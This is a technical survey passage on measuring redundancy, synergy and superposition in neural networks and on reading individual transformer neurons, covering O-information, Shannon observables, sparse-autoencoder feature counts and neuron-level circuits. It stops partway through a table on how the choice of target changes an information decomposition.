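Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, build their measure from two older ones. Total correlation compares the entropies of the variables taken one at a time with the entropy of the whole group:

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

It is zero when the variables are independent. Dual total correlation starts from the entropy of the group and subtracts whatever uncertainty remains in each variable once all the others are known:

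DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

The remainder is the part of the group's entropy that at least two variables share. O-information is the difference between the two:

Ω = TC − DTC.

A positive value means that redundancy dominates the group, and a negative value means that synergy does.

If three neurons are copies of one fair bit, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the group, so TC = 3 − 1 = 2. The other two neurons fully determine each neuron, so DTC equals the group's entropy, 1, and the O-information is 2 − 1 = +1. If instead two neurons are independent fair bits and the third is their exclusive-or, the group has an entropy of 2 bits, so TC = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two neurons still determine the third, so DTC = 2 and the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1.

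| Three neurons | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Each holds a copied bit and one bit of an exclusive-or | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For three variables, O-information equals co-information, which is redundancy minus synergy. With four or more variables, co-information no longer measures that balance, and Rosas and colleagues propose O-information as the extension that does. O-information requires only 2n + 1 entropies for n neurons, or 201 for a hundred, but the entropy of a large group is hard to estimate from limited data.

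The last row of the table shows that O-information, like co-information, can be zero when redundancy and synergy are both large. Reporting TC and DTC separately avoids this confusion. However, all three measure how the neurons in a group depend on one another, not what any one neuron encodes, and there is no similar fix for this. Their values do not change when two neurons swap places, and they would be the same whether the copied bit meant "this text is in French" or was random noise.

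In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) measured O-information in 20 small networks that classified MNIST digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and at least 96% accuracy. In every layer, they looked for the groups of neurons with the highest and lowest O-information by searching small groups exhaustively and then adding one neuron at a time. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. They suggest this is because early neurons detect features that many digits share, such as edges, while later ones specialise for the decision.

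However, this analysis was not label-free, because Clauw and colleagues included the digit's label as a variable in every group. Their scores combine how the neurons depend on each other with how the neurons jointly depend on the label. A score could still be computed without the label, but it would no longer be about classification.

Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic groups mattered by resetting those neurons to their initial weights and retraining them with the remaining neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than it did with neurons picked at random. With neurons picked for their individual mutual information with the label, it fell about as much as with the random ones. This is decent evidence that scoring neurons as a group can identify useful ones that scoring them individually would miss, at least in networks this small.

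The layer pattern is less certain. Amjad and colleagues had found signs of increasing redundancy in later layers. Clauw and colleagues attribute the conflict to the weakness of measuring neurons separately, but their estimator could also contribute to it. The estimator transforms each neuron's values to a Gaussian distribution, then applies the entropy formula for jointly Gaussian variables, which depends only on correlations between pairs. Every pair in an exclusive-or is independent, so the estimator would treat three neurons related by a pure exclusive-or as unrelated. The synergy it found in the last layer must therefore be a less extreme kind that affects pairwise correlations.

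### Sorting dependence by group size

A single number for a layer hides whether the dependence is among pairs or only appears in larger groups. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, split total correlation by group size. For groups of size k, they define

C(k) = [ Σ H(X_A) over all groups A of size k ] / (n−1 choose k−1) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

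The divisor is the number of groups that each variable belongs to. C(1) is the total correlation and C(n) is zero. The drop from C(k−1) to C(k) is the dependence attributed to order k, and the drops add up to the total correlation. For the exclusive-or, C goes from 1 to 1 to 0, which correctly puts the whole bit at order three. For three copies, C goes from 2 to 0.5 to 0, which puts half a bit at order three even though comparing the neurons in pairs would fully reveal how they are related.

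The number of groups soon becomes too large to list, so Reing and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each variable from increasingly large sets of the others. They used it on recordings of 160 cells in a salamander's retina, with about 300,000 samples over two hours and no information about what the animal was shown. Of the dependence the network found up to order six, 54% appeared in the step from two cells to three. But the exact orders are unreliable. In a test on artificial data whose only structure involved five variables at once, the network detected much of that structure at order four.

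Reing and colleagues also have a version with a target, which measures how much the average uncertainty about the target falls when an observer sees k sources instead of k − 1. Ehrlich and colleagues compared this version with representational complexity and found that it gave higher values. By the end of training, PID attributed more of the information to single neurons than Reing and colleagues' terms did, which left more of it at higher orders.

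Some of that gap probably comes from the averaging. Suppose one neuron out of five copies a binary label and the other four are noise. A random group of k neurons includes the informative one with probability k/5, so each of the five orders gets a fifth of a bit, and the average order is 3. Yet a single neuron is enough to read the label, and any PID without negative atoms would give a complexity of 1. Reing and colleagues accept a related limitation. Their first-order term combines redundant and unique information, which they regard as unavoidable in a decomposition with so few terms. But their method needs no redundancy measure, and Ehrlich and colleagues agree that it is easier to apply to larger numbers of neurons.

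### Averages that do not depend on the redundancy measure

Several of the researchers who developed PID for neural networks have since proposed a cheaper alternative themselves. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, which they first called Shannon invariants, show that some averages over the atoms can be computed without knowing any individual atom. One is the average degree of redundancy, which is the number of single neurons that can provide a typical piece of information about the target:

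r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

The other is the average degree of vulnerability, the number of neurons whose individual loss would make that piece of information unavailable:

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all the other neurons) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

If three neurons all copy the target, r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0. If the target is the parity of three independent bits, r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3. Both can also be low, because a bit that can be read from any two of three neurons, but not from one alone, adds nothing to either average. Both formulas contain only ordinary mutual information, so their values don't depend on which redundancy measure is chosen. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

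On a digit classifier with layers of five neurons, vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run. Applying dropout to one neuron of a layer at a time reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold without affecting accuracy. Gutknecht and colleagues then silenced each neuron in the ordinary trained networks. Each neuron's term in v̄ predicted how much test accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all three layers. Common measures of importance, such as the size of a neuron's weights, mostly did not predict this drop.

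That term is the neuron's conditional mutual information with the label, divided by the layer's total, so it does not separate unique from synergistic information. The distinction seems to matter little for deciding which neurons a network can do without, since losing a neuron destroys both. A researcher would still need PID to tell whether they can interpret that neuron by itself.

The tradeoff for this scale is that r̄ and v̄ don't show which neurons share information with which others, and both formulas still contain a target. In the classifier, the target was the digit's label. Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, on photographs of faces. Its largest layers had 2,048 units, and the target was the photograph itself.

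Making the input the target brings the method back to activations alone. In a network without internal randomness, I(Xᵢ;input) = H(Xᵢ), and substituting this into the two formulas gives

r̄ = 1 + TC/H and v̄ = 1 − DTC/H,

where H is the entropy of the whole layer. The input has dropped out, and what remains is total correlation and dual total correlation on a different scale. Gutknecht and colleagues' networks round activations with some randomness, so the equalities hold only approximately there. They found more redundancy in the layers that reconstruct the face than in layers of the same size that compress it. With 128 units in the narrowest layer, vulnerability was zero everywhere, to within numerical error. A measure that is zero in every layer cannot distinguish one unit from another, so the per-neuron score that worked so well with labels offers little here.

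### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

These quantities describe neurons, so none of them measures superposition, which concerns features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the features and then uses an entropy to count them.

They start by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the N activations x of a layer and computes a longer list of D feature values,

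z = ReLU(Wx + b).

It then rebuilds x as a sum of D learned directions, each multiplied by its feature value. These directions are called the dictionary. Training doesn't require anyone to specify what the features mean. It minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|zᵢ|, which pushes most feature values to zero on any given input.

Next, Bereska and colleagues add up each feature's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. The resulting shares pᵢ sum to one, so they have an entropy, and its exponential is the effective number of features:

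F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Their measure of superposition is the number of effective features per neuron, ψ = F/N. If a layer of four neurons represents eight features that each take 1/8 of the total activation, F = 8 and ψ = 2. If one feature instead takes half the total and the other seven split the rest equally, F falls to about 5.3 and ψ to 1.3. Rare and weak features count for less, so the measure needs no threshold for when a feature exists.

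The measure is also correct for the rotated pair of neurons from earlier, which are polysemantic without superposition. A sparse autoencoder that found the two original directions would give two equally used features in two neurons, so ψ would be 1.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models that compress 20 known features into five neurons. They computed reference values from each model's weights, then estimated those values using only a sparse autoencoder's output. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. An alternative measure based on the size of the weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

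They then applied the measure to several kinds of trained network:

- Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half in networks that computed the parity of small sets of bits. Other researchers had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, by spreading each feature over several of them. If both findings hold, feature mixing in single neurons can go up while superposition goes down.
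- Small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence never exceeded one effective feature per neuron. Compressing them further made them fail instead. The likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, while superposition works best when features are rarely active together.
- In a network learning modular addition, the count dropped sharply at the moment when it began to give correct answers on examples it had not seen.
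- In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 dictionary features were active in one early layer, and the measure reduced them to 5,600 effective ones. Another figure in the paper puts the same layer at 10,000, or about 20 per neuron.

The most surprising results came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it. An earlier hypothesis held that superposition makes networks easy to fool, so adversarial training should reduce it. But the number of effective features as much as doubled in two-class classifiers, and fell by up to 60% in ten-class ones. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons like these, between networks measured in the same way, and do not treat it as a literal number of features.

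That caution is justified, because the count depends on the dictionary. In one test on a layer of 64 neurons, the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer. With the penalty λ at 0.1 or above, the count levelled off, though at 10 the features disappeared. With λ at 0.01, the count kept growing because the autoencoder was splitting single features into finer ones. The researcher therefore chooses a penalty instead of labels, which is less arbitrary than choosing a list of concepts but still affects the answer. The calculation also treats features as contributing independently, so it ignores synergy between them, as Bereska and colleagues note.

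Dividing by the number of neurons can also miss superposition, because features can overlap even when there is plenty of room for them. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks with 16 neurons per layer to recognise loops of three, four, five and six nodes in a graph. In 88% of the runs with one architecture, at least two of the four feature directions were nearly parallel. Yet four equally used features in 16 neurons would give ψ = 0.25, which suggests no superposition.

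Pertl and colleagues use a similar formula, but to estimate how many independent directions the features occupy. They take the exponential of an entropy as this estimate, then divide the number of features by it. Values above 1 mean that features share directions, regardless of the layer's width. The index shows what the label-free count can miss, but it doesn't remove the need for labels, because Pertl and colleagues used them to find the feature directions.

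### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary for any set of activations, including those of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored both sets of autoencoders in the usual ways and compared the results.

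One of those scores measures how well a feature can be explained in words. A language model is given passages where the feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to pick out the words that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, though the gap was wider in the smaller models. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks. In a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers as its input, explanation scores were close to chance, so the test can detect a lack of structure.

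Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself consists of many rarely occurring features, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this structure. They did find one measure that separated trained from random models, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens (words or parts of words). In trained models this entropy rose in later layers, which fits with features becoming more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens.

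Shi and colleagues describe a related 2026 study that concerns the dictionary rather than the network. In it, Korznikov and colleagues kept a sparse autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and its scores on several common tests were still close to those of fully trained autoencoders.

This means that good explanation and reconstruction scores can't establish that the dictionary behind the entropy count is sound. It doesn't refute the count itself, which uses neither score, but a figure such as 5,600 effective features in a layer of Pythia-70M could partly reflect the variety of words in the text. Computing F for a copy of the model with random weights would test this by showing how much of the count remains.

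### A score for one neuron's output

Sawmya and colleagues proposed a measure for single neurons in 2025 that needs neither a target nor a dictionary. It rescales a neuron's outputs to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computes the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a Gaussian. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron with Gaussian outputs scores 0, and one whose rescaled outputs are +1 half the time and −1 the other half scores about 0.54.

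A high score is meant to identify "entangled" neurons, which have to give very different outputs for similar inputs. A separate quantity, called mapping difficulty, measures this directly. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports both for every neuron in one part of each layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using text from Wikipedia. The two measures agree closely. In an early layer, about 83% of the neurons in the top 1% on one measure were also in the top 1% on the other. The agreement with simpler descriptions of the distribution, such as its asymmetry, was much weaker.

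Scoring a neuron by how far its outputs are from a Gaussian distribution takes little enough compute to do for every neuron in a large model, and it picks out neurons that do something unusual. It is less clear that the score measures feature mixing. A neuron that cleanly detects one feature has outputs in two clumps, which is far from Gaussian, so it gets a high score. A neuron that adds up small contributions from hundreds of unrelated features has nearly Gaussian outputs, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards that shape. It would get a low score even though it is about as mixed as a neuron can be. Two neurons with the same distribution of outputs always get the same score, even if one responds to French and the other to closing brackets, so a researcher has to look at the inputs to tell which is which.

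## The case for reading neurons by what they respond to and what they do

In a third approach, a researcher, or more often a language model, reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, writes a description such as "mentions of Colorado", and tests whether the description predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The researcher can also examine what the neuron adds to the network's output. This approach doesn't require choosing a redundancy measure or estimating the entropy of a whole layer.

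This approach went out of favour in 2023. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons are polysemantic. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2025 and 2026, several groups went back to neurons and got far better results, which started a dispute over how polysemantic neurons are.

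### What a neuron adds

The neurons in dispute are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In recent models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream x, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

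a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first sum works as a gate. The second sum can have either sign, so the activation a can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Researchers treat each sign separately and call it a pole of the neuron. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by training. A full description therefore covers when a is large and what w does to the output.

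### One main job per neuron

Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and previously started a 2023 project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

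Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect offshoots of what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. The essay also reinterprets InceptionV1, the image network that supplied many early examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

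These are preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description can ignore the weak activations in between without missing much.

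To find out how many jobs a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues look at the circuits it takes part in:

1. They take inputs on which the neuron is strongly active and trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. This gives a small circuit for each input.
2. They work out what the neuron does in each circuit.
3. They cluster the circuits, and each cluster is a "mode" of the neuron.

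Two passages with no obvious connection can fall into the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their method relies less on human judgment about which topics belong together, but clustering still needs a rule for how similar two circuits must be to share a mode.

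AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the reversible damage from silencing the neuron. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

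Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. It is much harder to exceed the activation of the strongest example in 10 billion tokens with a wrong description.

### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, put more weight on what a neuron writes than on what activates it. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. To read a neuron's output vector w, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, this tool measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the model's present and future outputs, averaged over many contexts. If J is the matrix of those average effects and W_U is the matrix that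 turns the final residual stream into a score for every token, then

scores = W_U J w.

The tokens with the highest scores indicate what the neuron makes the model more likely to say.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why it matters to look at both a neuron's inputs and its output. It adds "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it does only one thing to the output. An existing machine-written description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

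Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that are polysemantic by the usual definition, since a neuron can respond to unrelated things at different times and contribute only one concept each time. The J-lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to its average, and that a version that mostly discards the groups of activations with poor readouts is more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

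They also addressed two other objections to reading neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Circuits made of neurons

If individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable, accounting for one behaviour should take many more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for instance, prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

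A circuit here is a set of units that is meant to account for the behaviour. To test one, Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other units with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m_none is the value with every unit averaged out. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone behaves like the whole model. They also did the reverse and averaged out only the circuit, in which case the same fraction should fall to 0.

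Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both tests, and were about as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the MLP block, where each number is a sum of contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. This did not apply to the rotated pair of neurons in the first section, where every rotation of the code was equally good.

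Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

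These interventions are strong evidence that some neurons have roles a person can name. They don't show that most do, because the 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions. A circuit can also be small even if its neurons have other roles in other contexts. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Prediction scores as a bound on information

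Testing a description is closer to information theory than it looks. Let T be a neuron's activation, and let D be the verdict of a judge who reads a passage and decides whether the description fits. Suppose a predictor uses D to assign a probability q(t|D) to each possible activation. Its average surprise, log₂(1/q), cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains in T once D is known. It follows that

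I(T;D) ≥ H(T) − average of log₂(1/q(T|D)).

A description that predicts a neuron's activations well must therefore share some minimum number of bits with them, and it can share at most H(T), the entropy of the activation.

Suppose the neuron is active in half the test passages and the judge is right 95% of the time. H(T) is 1 bit and the average surprise is 0.29 bits, so the description shares at least 0.71 bits with the neuron. But accuracy means little unless we know how often the neuron is active. If it is active in only 3% of passages, a judge who always says "silent" is right 97% of the time while providing no information. A judge who is right on 95% of the active passages and 95% of the silent ones provides about 0.11 of the available 0.19 bits, and 63% of that judge's "active" verdicts are wrong. Tigges and colleagues' detection score therefore doesn't determine how much a description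 reveals about a neuron in ordinary text. Their simulation score doesn't either, since it measures recovered performance rather than how well the model predicted the activations.

The bound can also reveal that a description is incomplete. For example, a neuron might be active on pictures of cats and pictures of cars, each of which makes up 5% of the inputs. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, but a perfect judge of "cats" supplies only 0.19 bits. The missing 0.28 bits show that something besides cats activates the neuron.

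A low score is harder to interpret, because the description might be wrong, the judge might apply it poorly, or there might be no short phrase that fits the neuron. The bound treats each neuron separately, so descriptions can't replace PID for questions about redundancy or synergy. Similar descriptions can still suggest which neurons to check.

### What counts as one concept

Cammarata concedes that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The researcher has to decide whether these are one thing or three, and whether the same idiom in two languages is one concept or two.

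Cammarata replies that the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron. A researcher can study a neuron directly if its inputs are related, but would first have to untangle an arbitrary mixture. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as "related", and a determined observer can find a connection between almost any two topics. The circuit-based modes of Tigges and colleagues are a better answer because they give evidence of a shared function.

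The neurons that respond to both senses of "bank" are a good test case. To separate the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

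They measured how similar the MLP activations were for each pair, using 407 words and nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. If shared meaning were the main cause of overlap, synonyms would have the more similar activations. Instead, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap in every model. In the largest one, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

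R_lex = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither),

which is positive when word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the model presumably worked out which sense was meant.

Ait Hou and Hwa then used only word identity to find neurons that respond reliably to one word. In GPT-2, about 67% of these neurons barely distinguished the word's senses, and 0.1% distinguished them strongly. Correcting for such neurons reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound, but the correction still leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained. It also needs sentences that people have labelled by sense.

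The "John" neuron looks like a similar case on the output side, since a password cracker and an evangelist share little except the name John. Whether the neuron has a single function depends on whether a name counts as a concept.

Other researchers still consider neurons a poor starting point. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They add that even a perfect list of features would not be enough to read a model from its weights, because features communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them separate. Two components that never interact in practice can therefore appear strongly connected in the weights. Tracing circuits on real inputs, as Tigges and colleagues do, partly guards against this error.

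Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes an intermediate position, that superposition-like compression occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression more. Splitting a model's weights into components also provides some evidence, since it yielded fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, Goodfire's results are compatible with the interference that Turner and colleagues describe.

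### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on 23 open models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. In Gemma 3, for example, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose all the same:

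| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes its "shared expert", which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that part untouched. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, the share that remained active under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

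Expert neurons might also look more selective than they are, because each expert sees only the tokens assigned to it by a component called the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

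All of this is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. Cammarata found that larger image networks replace a general car neuron with several for particular kinds of car, and such specialisation could raise the number of active neurons without making any neuron's function more mixed. But the approach takes more work when more neurons are active. Even if every description were accurate, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would need hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

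### Are machine-written descriptions labels?

In the bound above, the judge's verdict D plays the same role as the class Y in the ordinary measures of selectivity, because the judge labels each passage as fitting the description or not. The J-lens also has a ready-made list of labels, the model's vocabulary.

Automated descriptions don't require anyone to list the concepts beforehand. Knauer and Rodner could only measure a neuron's selectivity for diagnostic codes on their list. For the descriptions that Arora and colleagues used, a language model generated 20 candidates for each neuron, a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate that gave the best predictions became the description. This is in effect a search for the label that shares the most information with the neuron, and it can find labels that nobody would have put on a list. For instance,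 the description of the "say a capital" neuron refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

A neuron can still get a different description when the dataset changes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that every reading of a neuron depends on the inputs a researcher shows the model and on the rule that turns activations into a statement. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about Goodfire's work. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

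Descriptions can also be plausible but wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa examined a sparse-autoencoder feature that a machine had labelled as intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale. It was active on 47.5% of inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". A prediction test on ordinary text should catch an error that large. But a good score on such a test would not show that the network had learned the feature, since Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can get similar explanation scores. Tests that silence or adjust a neuron are more informative here, because they measure whether the model uses it.

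Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, measured what researchers lose by working without labelled examples. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons using the passages that activated them, their machine-written descriptions and their J-lens readouts. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing the neurons required no labelled passages, but someone still had to specify in words what to look for.

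## What can take the place of the label

PID requires a target variable, but the theory does not specify which one to use. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, list the target among the choices a researcher has to justify on other grounds, along with the units, the timescale and the redundancy measure. Without labels, some other variable has to be the target. The input is the obvious candidate, since every network has one and nobody has to annotate it.

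### Why the whole input does not work for a single unit

In a network without internal randomness, the input X determines a unit's activation T, so the mutual information I(T;X) equals the unit's entropy, H(T). It measures how varied the unit's activity is, but not what the unit distinguishes. Suppose half the passages in a dataset are French, and half have an even number of letters. A neuron that is active only on the French passages and a neuron that is active only on the passages with an even number of letters each carry 1 bit about the input.

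Entropy can also stay high while a neuron becomes less useful. In the generative models of Tax and colleagues, the average entropy of a hidden neuron settled between 0.8 and 0.9 bits, close to the maximum of 1. It stayed there even as about half the neurons lost information about the digit.

Ehrlich and colleagues point out that the information between the input and a layer of continuous activations is either infinite or fixed at the entropy of the dataset. Rounding the activations gives a finite value, but for a single unit that value is again just the unit's entropy.

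Adding a second unit helps less than one might hope. For two units A and B, the input drops out of the co-information, just as it did from Gutknecht and colleagues' averages, and leaves

R − S = I(A;B).

Since mutual information is never negative, redundancy is always at least as large as synergy, whatever the two units encode.

Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, used the input image as the target for pairs of feature maps, the grids of activations that the filters of an image network produce. They saw no agreed way to separate redundant (R), unique (U₁ and U₂) and synergistic (S) information, so they computed two combinations, R − S and U₁ + U₂ + 2S. With exact probabilities and no randomness, the first would be the mutual information between the two maps, and the second would be the sum of the uncertainty left in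 each map once the other is known. Yu and colleagues estimated both from similarities among the 128 images in a batch, so their figures may not match these quantities exactly. Neither combination can show what a feature map responds to.

An autoencoder's reconstruction is little better as a target. It differs from the input only in the information the network has lost, so it can show little more than whether a unit's activity is preserved in the output.

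### The same two units with different targets

A narrower target avoids the entropy problem, but the answer then depends on which target the researcher picks. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let unit A = x₁ and unit B = x₁ xor x₂.

When the target is x₁, A determines it, while B alone gives no information about it because x₂ is equally likely to have flipped x₁ or left it unchanged. All the information about x₁ is therefore unique to A.

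With x₂ as the target, A alone gives no information because the two bits are independent. B alone gives none either, because the unknown bit x₁ might have flipped its value. Together they determine x₂, which equals A xor B, so all the information they give about it is synergistic.

| Target Y | I(A;Y) | I(B;Y) | I(A,B;Y) | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to A |
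| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit of synergy |
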